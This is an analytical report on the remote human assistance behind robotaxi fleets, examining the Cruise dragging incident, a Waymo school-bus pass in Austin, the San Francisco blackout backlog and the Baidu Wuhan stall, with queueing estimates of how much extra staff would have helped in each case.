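The car moved off because its software misclassified the collision as a side impact. Just before the impact, its laser sensors detected little of the woman except a raised leg. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after this kind of side impact instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the software did not register this because of an error in its map. The car could have driven up to 100 feet in search of a place to stop, and it stopped sooner only because her body was interfering with a wheel.

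What the remote staff saw is less certain. According to the notes of a Cruise employee who interviewed members of the team about a week later, one had seen the "ped flung onto hood of AV" and heard bumps, and another had seen that the car "was already pulling over to the side". The first was apparently watching delayed video, since the collision happened before anyone connected. *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup to cautionary tale* (Mathews, 2024) reports that a three-second clip reached the staff's screens after the car had begun to pull over.

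Quinn Emanuel could not question these two people. Cruise had laid them off before the firm learned of them, and one declined an interview while the other did not respond. Koopman concludes that the remote staff seemed to know about the dragging almost immediately. The notes support the weaker claim that the staff knew the car had hit someone and was moving. The notes don't show that anyone realised the woman was underneath the car.

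### Whether a person could have stopped the car

According to Exponent's review of research, drivers take about 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond to a hazard they expect, and 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected one at night. This includes the time to notice the hazard, identify it, choose a response and carry it out. Glare and poor contrast add to the delay.

Those figures are for people already watching the road from the driver's seat. A remote assistant probably needs longer, because they join in the middle of an event, on a street they were not looking at, and may have been helping a car in another city moments before.

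Even with a driver's reflexes, the Cruise staff could have done very little. If they connected after five seconds and reacted in 1.1 seconds, a stop command would have come 6.1 seconds after the impact, when the car was already stopping by itself. If they connected after three seconds and reacted in two, they would have gained less than a second. Both calculations assume they had a stop command ready to use.

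A few more assistants would not have changed this. The staff connected within five seconds, so the car was evidently not waiting in a queue.

A person watching only this car might have helped. With transmission delays like Waymo's and the reaction times above, that person's command would have reached the car between 1.4 and 3.5 seconds after the impact. The car would then have begun to stop less than two seconds after moving off, instead of four. The person probably could not have prevented the first impact, since Exponent found that a reasonable driver in the car would likely have hit her too. Having someone watch each car would also cost at least as much as having someone drive it.

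Koopman proposes a much cheaper remedy. After a collision that might involve a person, the car would stay still until remote staff had looked at the scene. He suggests that Cruise may have chosen not to do this because of criticism that its stopped cars were blocking traffic.

If the car waited, staffing would matter, but only slightly. In the earlier example of 1,000 vehicles with 41 assistants, 4% of requests had to wait, for about three seconds on average. It is worth keeping a car stopped in a traffic lane for a few more seconds to avoid driving over someone.

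Waymo does not appear to require its cars to wait for confirmation from staff before pulling over after a collision. It told Markey that a collision alert is designed to reach staff in about 100 milliseconds, but that the car is designed to pull over "with or without this confirmation". However, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes a Waymo car that hit a pupil in Santa Monica, California, stopped in its lane almost immediately, and stayed there. An assistant in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. The child had minor injuries.

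### After the Cruise car stopped

The Cruise staff had much more time once the car was at rest. A bystander's 911 call reached dispatchers about two minutes after the collision, and Koopman found no indication that Cruise or its contractors ever called 911. Emergency crews arrived within eight minutes. They used the car's communication link to ask the remote staff to keep the car still while they freed the woman.

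Information also moved slowly inside the company. The remote staff had described the crash as a "minor collision", and 20 minutes after the crash Cruise gave it a low severity rating to match. Cruise raised the rating about two hours after the crash. At 3:45 am, an engineer looking through data from the remote assistance centre worked out that the car had moved with the woman underneath, and told colleagues. Quinn Emanuel found no indication that Cruise had spoken to the remote staff involved until the internal review later that month.

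The car had moved off before anyone connected to it, so the "minor collision" label did not cause the dragging. A Cruise engineer preparing to brief federal regulators nevertheless planned to cite the label as the reason the car pulled over.

Better procedures could have fixed most of these later failures without extra staff. Koopman recommends that assistants call emergency services as soon as they have reason to think someone may be hurt. The Santa Monica case shows this is practical.

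### A wrong answer about a school bus

Waymo's software had mishandled stopped school buses before the January 2026 case. In October 2025 the federal vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry after a Waymo car passed a stopped bus in Atlanta (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*). Texas officials then reported at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). In December Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software.

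NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the next case, which involved a remote assistant. At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required other drivers to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

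The Waymo car sent a request with the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus, this time on the Waymo car's side of the road. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none hit anyone.

The Star reports that the passing cars prompted the question, but the NTSB's account does not make that link. If The Star is right, other drivers' illegal passing led the software to question a correct decision, and it may also have misled the assistant.

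The NTSB has not published a cause for the wrong answer. An ordinary mistake seems more likely, such as overlooking the bus's lights in the video or looking at the wrong vehicle, than either of the two possible explanations raised by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, which both seem unlikely. The first is that the assistant lacked an American driving licence, but the assistant worked in Michigan, and Waymo's staff with foreign licences were in the Philippines. The second is that a slow connection delivered outdated information, but the usual transmission delay is a fraction of a second, and the bus was standing still with its signals on.

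The NTSB's account is preliminary. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it would come out in 2027 at the earliest.

The car's software made the right choice this time, but the earlier cases showed that it could not be relied on to do so, so we can't conclude that the car would do better without human help. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* reports that a Waymo car passed another stopped bus on 25 March, after the recall.

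### Whether vehicles reject unsafe advice

All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would refuse dangerous advice. Interiano wrote that Aurora's system would not accept a recommendation "if it is not safe to do so", and Nuro wrote that its system is designed to override risky inputs. Waymo gave its assurance five weeks after the Austin incident, which Markey's office considers a reason to doubt the whole industry's assurance.

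The assurance is more believable for suggested paths than for some other kinds of advice. A vehicle can check a path against its own sensors, as in Waymo's example of the cyclist, even if the assistant is wrong. Waymo's most specific wording is that the system will refuse unsafe "path suggestions".

In Austin, the assistant answered a factual question instead of suggesting a path. The car sent the question because its software had not determined whether the bus's stop signals were active, so it had no firm answer of its own to compare with the assistant's "No". Another car had just driven along the road ahead, so it was presumably clear, and a check for obstacles would have found nothing wrong. The danger was that a child might step out from behind the bus, which is what the stop signals warn drivers about.

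Waymo's statement about paths can thus be true even though its car followed dangerous advice. The broader promise that a vehicle will reject any unsafe advice does not hold when the advice depends on facts the vehicle cannot verify, which may be when it most needs help.

Companies could protect against such errors by having the software require much stronger evidence for a "no" than for a "yes", or ignore a "no" until the bus moved away. A wrong "no" could lead to a child's death, while a wrong "yes" would leave the car waiting a little longer behind a bus that had finished loading. These precautions would cause some needless delays, and a car that waited too long would eventually obstruct traffic.

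### What more assistants would change

The staffing ratio affects how long a stopped car waits, how rushed its assistant is and whether a specialist is free. It has almost no effect on what the car does before an assistant connects, or on which of the assistant's answers its software accepts.

Haste is the hardest of these effects to measure. In the earlier examples, where a request takes 36 seconds, the 11 assistants serving 200 vehicles each have an average of 30 seconds free between requests. The 335 assistants serving 10,000 vehicles each have an average of four seconds to stop thinking about one street before they start to make sense of another. Assistants probably make more mistakes at that pace, even though requests in the larger fleet are answered sooner on average.

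Companies take some precautions. May Mobility's reply to Markey describes a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. Waymo has a programme to assess "cognitive overload", and if an assistant makes a mistake, it withdraws their certification until they have retrained. But it also grades assistants on handling time, which could encourage them to answer before they are sure.

No public figures show how often assistants make mistakes. Markey asked the companies to describe every crash or near miss that remote assistance had contributed to. Motional said it had none, while Waymo and May Mobility withheld the information as confidential. The NTSB's preliminary account also omits how busy the assistant in Novi was and how long they took to answer, so nobody outside the investigation can tell whether haste contributed.

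Spare assistants could provide a second opinion. A company might require two people to agree before a car passes a possible school bus. If each was wrong one time in 100 and their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong one time in 10,000. The real improvement would be smaller, because both would be looking at the same video and could overlook the same thing. The extra cost would be low if such questions were rare, and the law would require the car to wait for a school bus anyway.

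Specialists, such as Waymo's Event Response Team, are a tighter constraint. Suppose each collision takes an hour to handle and collisions keep one specialist busy on average. According to the Erlang C formula, with a team of two, a third of new collisions would have to wait, for an average of an hour. With four people, only 2% would have to wait, for an average of about 20 minutes. An ordinary assistant could still call 911 in the meantime, if the company had trained and authorised them to do so.

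## When many vehicles ask at once: the San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic signals went dark, and Waymo's cars sent requests faster than its remote assistants could answer. Some cars waited for answers in the middle of junctions. By the time Waymo suspended its service that evening, its cars had delayed an ambulance and firefighters at two fires.

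The harm came from hundreds of cars needing help from the same small group of people within about an hour, which the ordinary staffing formula doesn't account for. No car did anything as dangerous as the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian.

### The afternoon and evening of 20 December

PG&E, the electricity utility, said the outage began at 1:09 pm, according to Smart Cities Dive. It peaked two hours later, when about 130,000 customers had no power. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and this seemed to work for most of the afternoon. In a January filing, Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) that its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first few hours.

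*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account, drawn from emergency calls and dispatch records. Firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm, found a Waymo car blocking the road, and had to move it to let other crews through. This was more than two hours before any backlog, so a shortage of assistants probably did not cause the blockage. At about 3 pm Waymo began calling some cars back because its own facilities had lost power too.

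The backlog began at about 5 pm, when cars at dark traffic signals sent far more confirmation requests than normal. Answers took longer, and some of the cars waited at the junctions for them.

The surge came two hours after the outage peaked, and the reason is unclear. The sun sets at about 5 pm in late December, so darkness may have made the cars less certain, and Saturday evening traffic may have increased the number of crossings. Crowds may also have contributed. Transport Topics quotes a stranded passenger named Riva, an artificial intelligence engineer, who thought his car didn't know what to do because so many people were crossing the unlit street. He spent about three minutes trying to reach customer support.

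The table covers the hour before Waymo stopped taking passengers. Most of the times come from the city's records. The mayor's text message comes from Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 5:00 pm | Requests to Waymo's assistants begin to far exceed the usual number |
| 5:14 | An ambulance sets out for a call near 7th Street; a disabled Waymo car stops it on the way |
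| 5:28 | City staff first call Waymo's hotline about the ambulance |
| 5:32 | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, and the city tells robotaxi companies to avoid the area |
| 5:43 | A dispatcher calls the hotline about a Waymo car that is blocking Grant Avenue completely |
| 5:46 | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo's chief executive about a blocked fire engine |
| 5:53 | The dispatcher calling about Grant Avenue is still on hold |
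| 5:55 | City staff ask again when a Waymo crew will reach the ambulance; Waymo suspends its service at about the same time |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Lurie sent four more messages over the next three hours, with the locations of other stuck cars.

Suspending the service did not clear the streets at once. The city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 pm, after the suspension. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response programme, later explained that the company had let passengers finish their trips. Waymo told its other cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. It resumed service the next day, except in areas that still had no power.

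San Francisco counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked city buses or trams, delaying one by 41 minutes. The city thinks its count is far too low, because its staff had more urgent things to do than fill in reports. Its 911 operators took about 40% more calls than on an average day, mostly about things other than driverless cars.

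Those operators also had to call Waymo. Between about 3 and 8 pm, they made 31 calls to its hotline for first responders. The calls lasted two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold, and one took 53 minutes. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo told city supervisors that the surge in requests had also slowed its hotline. The hotline and the control room therefore probably share some staff.

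### Counting the stalls

Waymo at first refused to say how often its cars had stalled. At a CPUC hearing on 9 January 2026, its lawyer Jack Stoddard told the judge that even the raw number was a trade secret. He argued that outsiders could combine it with a map of the dark signals to work out how heavily Waymo uses its fleet, according to the transcript, CPUC's *Prehearing Conference* (2026). Waymo voluntarily published the number three weeks later.

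During the blackout, Waymo cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which they could not proceed without outside help. 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and they averaged nearly two stops each. SFCTA's summary refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the 1,593 figure counts stops, not vehicles.

Waymo cautioned that some of these stops were unrelated to dark signals and that ordinary congestion can also cause them. A rough calculation suggests that the ordinary share was small. If all 829 cars had driven for the full 11 hours at the fleet's average of 8 miles an hour, they would have covered about 73,000 miles. At the summer 2026 California rate of 4.9 remote assistance stops per 1,000 miles, they would have stopped about 360 times. If that rate counts the same kind of stop as the blackout total, ordinary conditions explain less than a quarter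 of the stops.

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so even if all 1,593 stops happened at dark signals, at least three-quarters of the crossings involved no long wait. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo had to send someone to retrieve a car at least 63 times, including some times when the car had parked out of the way.

These numbers don't show how long the cars blocked traffic, because a two-minute stop and a two-hour stop each count as one event. Waymo declined to tell the supervisors how long the obstructions lasted.

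### Lost mobile service or too many requests

Several experts at first suspected that the cars had lost contact with the control room. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* reported that the blackout had knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic signals, and Waymo had not yet explained why its cars stayed where they were. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* listed lost mobile service among several possible explanations. The others were that the cars might have received advice and rejected it as unsafe, or that Waymo might have managed its queue so badly that delays were longer than a shortage of assistants alone would cause.

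Three days after the blackout, Waymo blamed a backlog of confirmation requests. The evidence mostly supports this. A car without a connection can't add a request to the queue, so a surge at the control room means many cars were still connected. Waymo also directed its fleet to pull over that evening, which required a working link to the cars. And it had little reason to invent a backlog, which reflects on its own planning, when a mobile outage would have been somebody else's fault.

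Weak mobile coverage may still have added to the delays on some streets. The two-hour gap between the peak of the outage and the surge doesn't rule this out, because backup batteries at mobile masts can run for hours before they fail. Waymo's account of the causes doesn't mention mobile service.

Smith's suspicion about the queue also remains plausible. He was struck by pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. An assistant who answers the car at the back of such a line cannot get it moving until the car at the front has moved. Waymo has since created a system for ranking urgent problems, which suggests that its earlier method was inadequate.

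The overload may not have been very large. Suppose each of the 7,000 crossings led to one request and each request took an assistant 30 seconds. Spread evenly from 1 to 6 pm, these requests would have kept 12 assistants busy. If half of them had come within one hour, they would have kept 29 assistants busy for that hour. If Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty, as it did in February 2026, ordinary work could already have occupied about 55 of them. The blackout would then have raised the number needed to between 67 and 84.

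At the upper end, the queue would at first have grown by 28 requests a minute. The estimate is crude. Many crossings probably needed no confirmation, but a dark junction full of pedestrians may take much longer than 30 seconds to assess, and cars stuck in the resulting traffic would have sent more requests.

### How a queue can hold most of a fleet

To illustrate how bad an overload can become, suppose a blackout raises the share of time each vehicle needs help from 3% to 15% in the earlier fleet of 1,000 vehicles with 41 assistants. If a request takes 30 seconds to handle, each vehicle drives for an average of 170 seconds between requests. A vehicle that needs help stays where it is until an assistant answers.

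The company would need about 175 assistants to keep answering promptly. Its 41 can answer 82 requests a minute, and each answer allows one vehicle to drive for 170 seconds. The number of vehicles moving at any moment is therefore:

vehicles moving = assistants × driving time between requests / handling time

With 41 assistants, about 232 vehicles (41 × 170 / 30) are driving, 41 are receiving help, and the remaining 727 are waiting. The assistants give 82 answers a minute, so each vehicle waits almost nine minutes for less than three minutes of driving. The queue stops growing at this point because waiting vehicles don't send new requests.

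| Vehicles on the road | Assistants | Vehicles moving | Vehicles waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 41 | 232 | 727 | 9 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 | 96 | 887 | 26 minutes |
| 1,000 | 82 | 465 | 453 | 3 minutes |
| 500 | 41 | 232 | 227 | 3 minutes |
| 2,000 | 41 | 232 | 1,727 | 21 minutes |

Once every assistant is busy, the number of vehicles moving depends only on how many assistants there are and how much driving each answer allows, not on fleet size. A company that doubled its fleet to 2,000 without hiring more assistants would still have 232 vehicles moving during the blackout, and the extra 1,000 would all be waiting in the street.

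The row with 17 assistants describes the earlier fleet with better software, whose vehicles need help only 1% of the time in ordinary traffic. If a blackout confuses these vehicles as much as the others, more of them get stuck and they wait three times as long. Better software protects a thinly staffed fleet only if it also improves how the vehicles handle the emergency.

With 41 assistants, the model would produce nearly 5,000 stops an hour, almost all longer than two minutes. Waymo recorded far fewer in the real blackout, 1,593 in 11 hours, probably partly because its cars crossed many dark signals without asking for help.

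The model also assumes that every vehicle waits for an answer, but Waymo says its vehicles usually resolve their own requests before an answer arrives. If a waiting vehicle resolved its own request after two minutes on average, the number of assistants would hardly matter. About 658 vehicles would be moving with 41 assistants and 616 with 17.

On 20 December, Waymo's cars may not have been able to resolve their own requests for help. In its January filing, Waymo wrote that cars uncertain about a dark signal wait until an assistant has dealt with the request. The cars may usually resolve requests themselves because the obstacle goes away, but a dark signal stays dark until the power returns.

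### Whether Waymo should have been ready

Koopman told Fortune that Waymo's trouble during the blackout looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. He argued that the company could not cope with so many robotaxis needing help at once and should have suspended its service as soon as they started having trouble. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the federal vehicle regulator who now heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, said the blackout was "not an edge case" because California loses power all the time, according to Axios.

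Waymo replied that the scale was new. It had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in earlier, smaller outages. At a hearing before city supervisors on 2 March 2026, its staff said they had not stopped service sooner because they wanted passengers to reach their destinations and because PG&E's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic, The Voice of San Francisco reported.

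Cummings has the stronger argument about whether Waymo could have foreseen the problem. The smaller outages had already shown Waymo that a dark signal could take up an assistant's time. The company could have multiplied that time by the number of cars and signals in a large part of the city and compared the result with the number of assistants on duty.

It is harder to judge whether Waymo should have stopped earlier. Waymo says that requests were manageable until about 5 pm and that it suspended service 55 minutes later. But the city's dispatchers had been calling since about 3 pm, and by then Waymo was already recalling cars because of power failures at its own buildings. It could at least have stopped accepting new passengers in the area without power while its assistants were still keeping up with requests.

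The hotline had also been a problem during an earlier emergency. On 8 June 2025, San Francisco's dispatchers called it five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

Waymo's tone changed between January and March. In its January filing, it told the CPUC that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues requiring new rules. In March it apologised to the supervisors, and Cooper called its delay in contacting the city "unacceptable". The city's evidence about the ambulance and the hotline came out between the two statements and probably made the first harder to repeat, though a company can admit a mistake and still oppose regulation.

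Tesla's representative told the January hearing that its ride-hailing cars in California, which have a driver behind the wheel, kept running without interruption during the blackout. Zoox, which was testing driverless cars in the city, was not ready to say how they had performed.

### Sending fewer requests

Waymo's main remedy is to make its cars less dependent on confirmation from staff. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which lets cars there rely more on their own detection of dead signals. One staff decision can therefore replace hundreds of separate requests. Waymo has also added an alert that warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase.

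In the model, this change is more effective than hiring. If it cut the share of time each vehicle needs help from 15% to 5%, the same 41 assistants could keep about 779 of the 1,000 vehicles moving, with waits of about two minutes. Doubling the staff to 82 without changing the software would keep only 465 moving.

The drawback is that cars will cross more junctions with dark traffic lights without the human check that Waymo once thought prudent. The change is probably still worthwhile, since assistants also make mistakes and a car that stops in a junction is a hazard. Waymo has not said how often assistants told a car not to cross, which would show how useful the check was. The fix also applies only to blackouts. Cars would need help with different problems in a flood, wildfire smoke or an earthquake, and many in a large fleet could still request it at the same time.

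### Putting fewer vehicles on the road

Making fewer robotaxis available when remote staff are overloaded, a remedy from Zoox's reply to Markey, works whatever the cause of the overload. In the model, 41 assistants can just keep up with about 273 vehicles, of which about 232 are moving at any moment. During an overload, the company could take the other 727 vehicles off the road and still carry nearly as many passengers, with hardly anyone stuck.

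This only works if the company acts early. A car already waiting at a dark junction may need an answer before it can drive to a parking space. The reports that San Francisco received after 5:55 pm fit this pattern. Ending trips early also creates problems for passengers, particularly when the city's trains are not running normally, as happened that evening. A company can avoid most of these problems if it first stops accepting new trips in the affected area and lets cars finish their current ones.

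### Finding more assistants

Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, who called the March hearing, concluded that Waymo needs more staff and must be able to expand to "a much larger workforce in emergencies". Most of those extra people would have to be on call and would need time to log in. On 20 December, the surge began nearly four hours after the outage started, and the service ended less than an hour after that. If Waymo had called people in when the power failed, instead of waiting for its own queue to grow, many of them could have been at work by 5 pm.

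In its January filing, Waymo mentions a team of incident managers on duty at all hours and more than 100 specialists they can call on. These people coordinate the company's response, and nothing in the filing suggests that they also answer requests from cars. At the March hearing, Waymo would not say when it would increase its capacity or how many remote workers it has per vehicle.

At the January hearing, Mark Gruberg of the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance doubted that any company could have enough remote operators for a major earthquake, which comes without warning. He has a stake in the issue because taxi drivers compete with Waymo, but the calculations support his doubt as long as assistants answer cars one at a time. Even in the modeled blackout, the company would need more than four times its usual staff.

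A company can also reassign assistants from one city to another. Waymo already has a worldwide pool, so this help was available on 20 December, but it was not enough. Distant staff are an advantage in a surge, although Mahmood objected to relying on assistants in the Philippines during a local emergency. During the blackout, those assistants had electricity, and it was Sunday morning in Manila.

Sharing assistants between cities also spreads delays from one city to the others. Suppose a company has 1,000 vehicles in each of three cities. In ordinary traffic, a shared pool needs 109 assistants, while three separate teams need 123 in total. If one city loses power and the shared assistants take requests in order of arrival, vehicles in all three cities wait nearly five minutes. About 350 vehicles keep moving in the city without power, compared with 232 if it had its own staff. But in the other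 two cities together, the number moving falls from 1,940 to about 1,510.

The company could protect those two cities by answering their vehicles first. That would leave only about 49 assistants for the blackout, enough to keep 278 vehicles moving. A shared pool is therefore most helpful to the city with the emergency when passengers elsewhere put up with worse service.

### Clearing the cars that block others

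Triage, or ranking requests by urgency, changes which cars move first without increasing the number that move. If 50 of the 727 waiting vehicles in the model were blocking junctions or fire engines, 41 assistants could answer all 50 in about a minute instead of making them wait nine. To prioritize those vehicles, the control room has to know which ones they are.

On Grant Avenue, city dispatchers knew which car was in the way but spent at least eight minutes on hold. A few more people answering the hotline might have helped more there than the same number in the general pool. SFCTA reports that Waymo has increased training for its hotline staff and introduced triage, but neither change guarantees that someone will answer a call.

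Commands to the whole fleet don't depend on the number of assistants. Waymo used one to tell its cars to pull over. San Francisco sent robotaxi companies a message to avoid the area around the Grant Avenue fire and repeated it five minutes later, yet a Waymo car still blocked a fire crew. Such a message can keep other cars away but does little about one already stuck there. A command to the whole fleet can also spread an error to every car, so a company would want to be sure its cars can find safe places to stop before it orders hundreds of them off the road.

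Some cars need a person on the spot, and the same traffic jam slows the crews who drive out to retrieve them. City staff called about the ambulance a second time, 27 minutes after the first call, and were still asking when a Waymo crew would arrive. Tow truck operators told reporters they had spent hours removing Waymo cars. The supervisors also discussed whether Waymo could pay workers from delivery companies such as DoorDash to help stalled cars. These workers may already be nearby, but they would need training and authority to move a car.

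When nobody from the company comes, police officers and firefighters have to move the car. San Francisco firefighters first try to direct it with hand signals. If that fails, they speak to the company through the car's external microphone and speaker. If the company can't move the car remotely, it may let a firefighter drive it away. Each step takes a firefighter away from the emergency.

The city documented at least four incidents on 20 December in which first responders moved stuck cars, while Waymo knew of two. The fire department was already handling 58% more calls than usual. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency management department, complained that her colleagues had become "a default roadside assistance" for the robotaxis. Waymo's representatives agreed at the hearing that the company relies too much on first responders to move its cars.

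### Lockdowns, evacuations and earthquakes

In his paper on emergency lockdowns, Goodall considers a future in which nearly all vehicles drive themselves and many have no steering wheel. He starts with Boston in April 2013, when the authorities asked people to stay indoors while police searched for one of the marathon bombers, and the streets emptied for most of a day. Such lockdowns are rare, partly because enforcing them takes so many people; Boston had the help of 19,000 National Guard troops.

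Automated vehicles would make a lockdown much easier to enforce. A government could ask a few mapping companies to mark roads as closed, put out traffic cones that the vehicles are programmed not to pass, or jam the wireless signals they use. Passengers could not take over the driving. Goodall worries that governments would then impose lockdowns too readily. He recommends keeping them as small and short as possible, with exceptions for medical emergencies and caregivers.

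The shortage of remote operators that Goodall calculated would do relatively little harm in a lockdown, because the authorities want most vehicles to stay where they are. It would do more harm in an evacuation, when vehicles need to leave. Goodall does not work through that case, but his numbers allow a rough estimate. If each of the 147,000 vehicles on the road in Boston needed one five-minute session, and all of the roughly 5,600 operators at work in the country helped, the last vehicle would wait more than two hours. That is too long to escape a fast-moving wildfire, and many vehicles would need help again at the next blocked road.

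These figures are for a country that has automated all its driving, so they are of little use for judging a fleet of 829 robotaxis. In San Francisco, the more immediate danger is that stopped robotaxis could get in the way of other people trying to escape. The city burned after the 1906 earthquake, and its officials expect a future earthquake to break gas pipes, start fires and damage roads. They want robotaxi companies to plan how to move their cars quickly off the routes that emergency vehicles and evacuees would use, and to test those plans with the city. Koopman has similarly proposed staging mock disasters at Waymo's test sites, with city officials taking part.

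Waymo's service area has grown. San Diego's transit agency protested the company's plan to expand in California, citing the San Francisco blackout and warning that stopped cars could block its trolley tracks. According to the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), staff ruled the protest out of scope because another state agency decides whether the vehicles can operate safely on public roads. But in May they asked Waymo how it would protect riders during major disruptions, and Waymo described its incident response teams, operational measures and messages to riders. The CPUC approved the expansion on 14 August 2026.

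## When the connection or the central system fails

On the evening of 31 March 2026, about 100 robotaxis stopped on the roads of Wuhan, China, and some passengers were stuck for nearly two hours. The cars belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the technology company Baidu. They had probably lost contact with Baidu's central computers or received faulty data from them. More assistants would not have kept the cars moving, because the cars' requests were probably not reaching them. In San Francisco three months earlier, by contrast, Waymo's assistants had received more requests than they could answer.

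### The evening of 31 March

Police received the first reports of stopped cars at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Traffic police and transport officials went to the cars with Apollo Go staff. A traffic officer said in a video that the failure affected at least 100 vehicles, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Caixin puts Baidu's Wuhan fleet at more than 1,000 cars, so perhaps one in ten stopped.

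Some of the cars stopped in traffic lanes on the city's ring roads. Other drivers rear-ended a few of them, but police reported no injuries.

*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) includes an account from one passenger, Lu Guanggu, who was on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. He said that the app still showed his trip as under way and that customer service did not answer his repeated calls. After about half an hour, the car played a recorded message giving a "network issue" as the cause. The car left the main carriageway only after the in-car emergency system responded. The trip, which usually takes 20 minutes, took nearly two hours. Apollo Go offered him two free rides and two vouchers worth 20 yuan (about $3) each.

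One passenger saw a message on the car's screen that the driving system had a fault and staff would arrive in about five minutes. After ten minutes the passenger pressed the emergency button, and an agent answered within seconds, blamed a network fault and offered a refund, according to Consumer Daily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026). The door opened normally and the passenger walked away. Another passenger pressed the button several times, was cut off each time, and needed more than 20 calls to reach customer service. The rescue crew was very slow to arrive, according to iFeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

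### Possible causes

Wuhan's police described the cause as a suspected "system failure", which could mean anything from a software fault in the cars to a fault in a data centre. On 2 April the city's transport bureau promised to publish the results of an investigation. Neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed the cause by late July, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). In September, Consumer Daily found no explanation from Baidu.

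Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's servers than suffered a fault in their driving software. Each car runs its own copy of the software, so 100 copies are unlikely to fail on the same evening unless something they share causes the failure. But Zhu inferred the lost connection from the pattern of stops and had no data from Baidu.

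*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日*, a July 2026 commentary on iFeng, states as fact, without giving a source, that a broken link to the servers triggered an automatic stop. An unnamed industry insider quoted by Consumer Daily thought the cars had probably run into something unexpected and stopped as a safety precaution. This explanation doesn't identify what triggered the precaution.

Passengers heard from both a Baidu recording and a Baidu agent that the network was at fault, although an agent reading from a script may not know the cause. Lu's app was working but had outdated information about his car, which fits a break between the car and the servers. The mobile network can't have failed everywhere, since passengers were making calls, including at least one through a car's emergency button. If the cars lost contact, the fault was therefore probably in Baidu's servers or the connection to them.

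The cars may instead have been connected but received bad data. Apollo Go had suspended its service in Wuhan in August 2024 because of a fault in its maps, according to Consumer Daily. A similar fault could stop many cars at once, and it would fit the on-screen message about the driving system at least as well as a lost connection. If only some cars had loaded the bad data, that might also explain why most of the fleet apparently kept running. However, the officer's figure of 100 was a minimum, and some of the other cars may have been parked at the time.

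### Cruise's stalls in San Francisco

Cruise had similar failures four years earlier. Wired reported in July 2022, citing internal company documents, that Cruise had lost contact with its whole fleet for about 20 minutes on 18 May. Staff could not see where the cars were, speak to passengers or use the tools for moving a stopped car. On the night of 28 June, nearly 60 cars stopped over a 90-minute period after losing contact with a Cruise server. Several of them blocked a junction near the city centre.

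On 11 August 2023, the day after state regulators allowed Cruise to expand its paid service, about ten of its cars stopped in the North Beach district. Cruise blamed mobile networks crowded by a large music festival in Golden Gate Park. The park is several miles from North Beach, so the explanation is hard to accept without data from the mobile operators.

If Cruise was right, the August stall had a different cause from the one in June 2022. The two kinds of failure look the same to a passenger or a driver stuck behind the car. A crowded network slows or interrupts contact with the cars in one area until people there stop using their phones or leave. A failed server can cut off cars all over a city, even where the mobile signal is strong.

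### From the vehicle to the control room

A request for help passes from the vehicle's modem through the mobile network to the company's servers, which assign it to an assistant in the control room. The answer comes back the same way. A break at any point leaves the vehicle without advice, but the number of vehicles affected and the remedy depend on where the break is.

| Where the chain breaks | Vehicles affected | What can restore contact |
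|---|---|---|
| The vehicle's modem or antenna | One | A second modem, or a crew sent to the car |
| The mobile network | Those in one area | A second mobile operator, or driving out of the area |
| The company's servers | A whole city or fleet | Backup servers that don't share the same fault |
| The control room | Any that need an answer from a person | Assistants at another centre |

Spare assistants help only in the last case, and only if they work somewhere else. In the other three cases, the driving software may still be working. The vehicle can then drive itself to a safe place if its designers allowed it to move without a connection.

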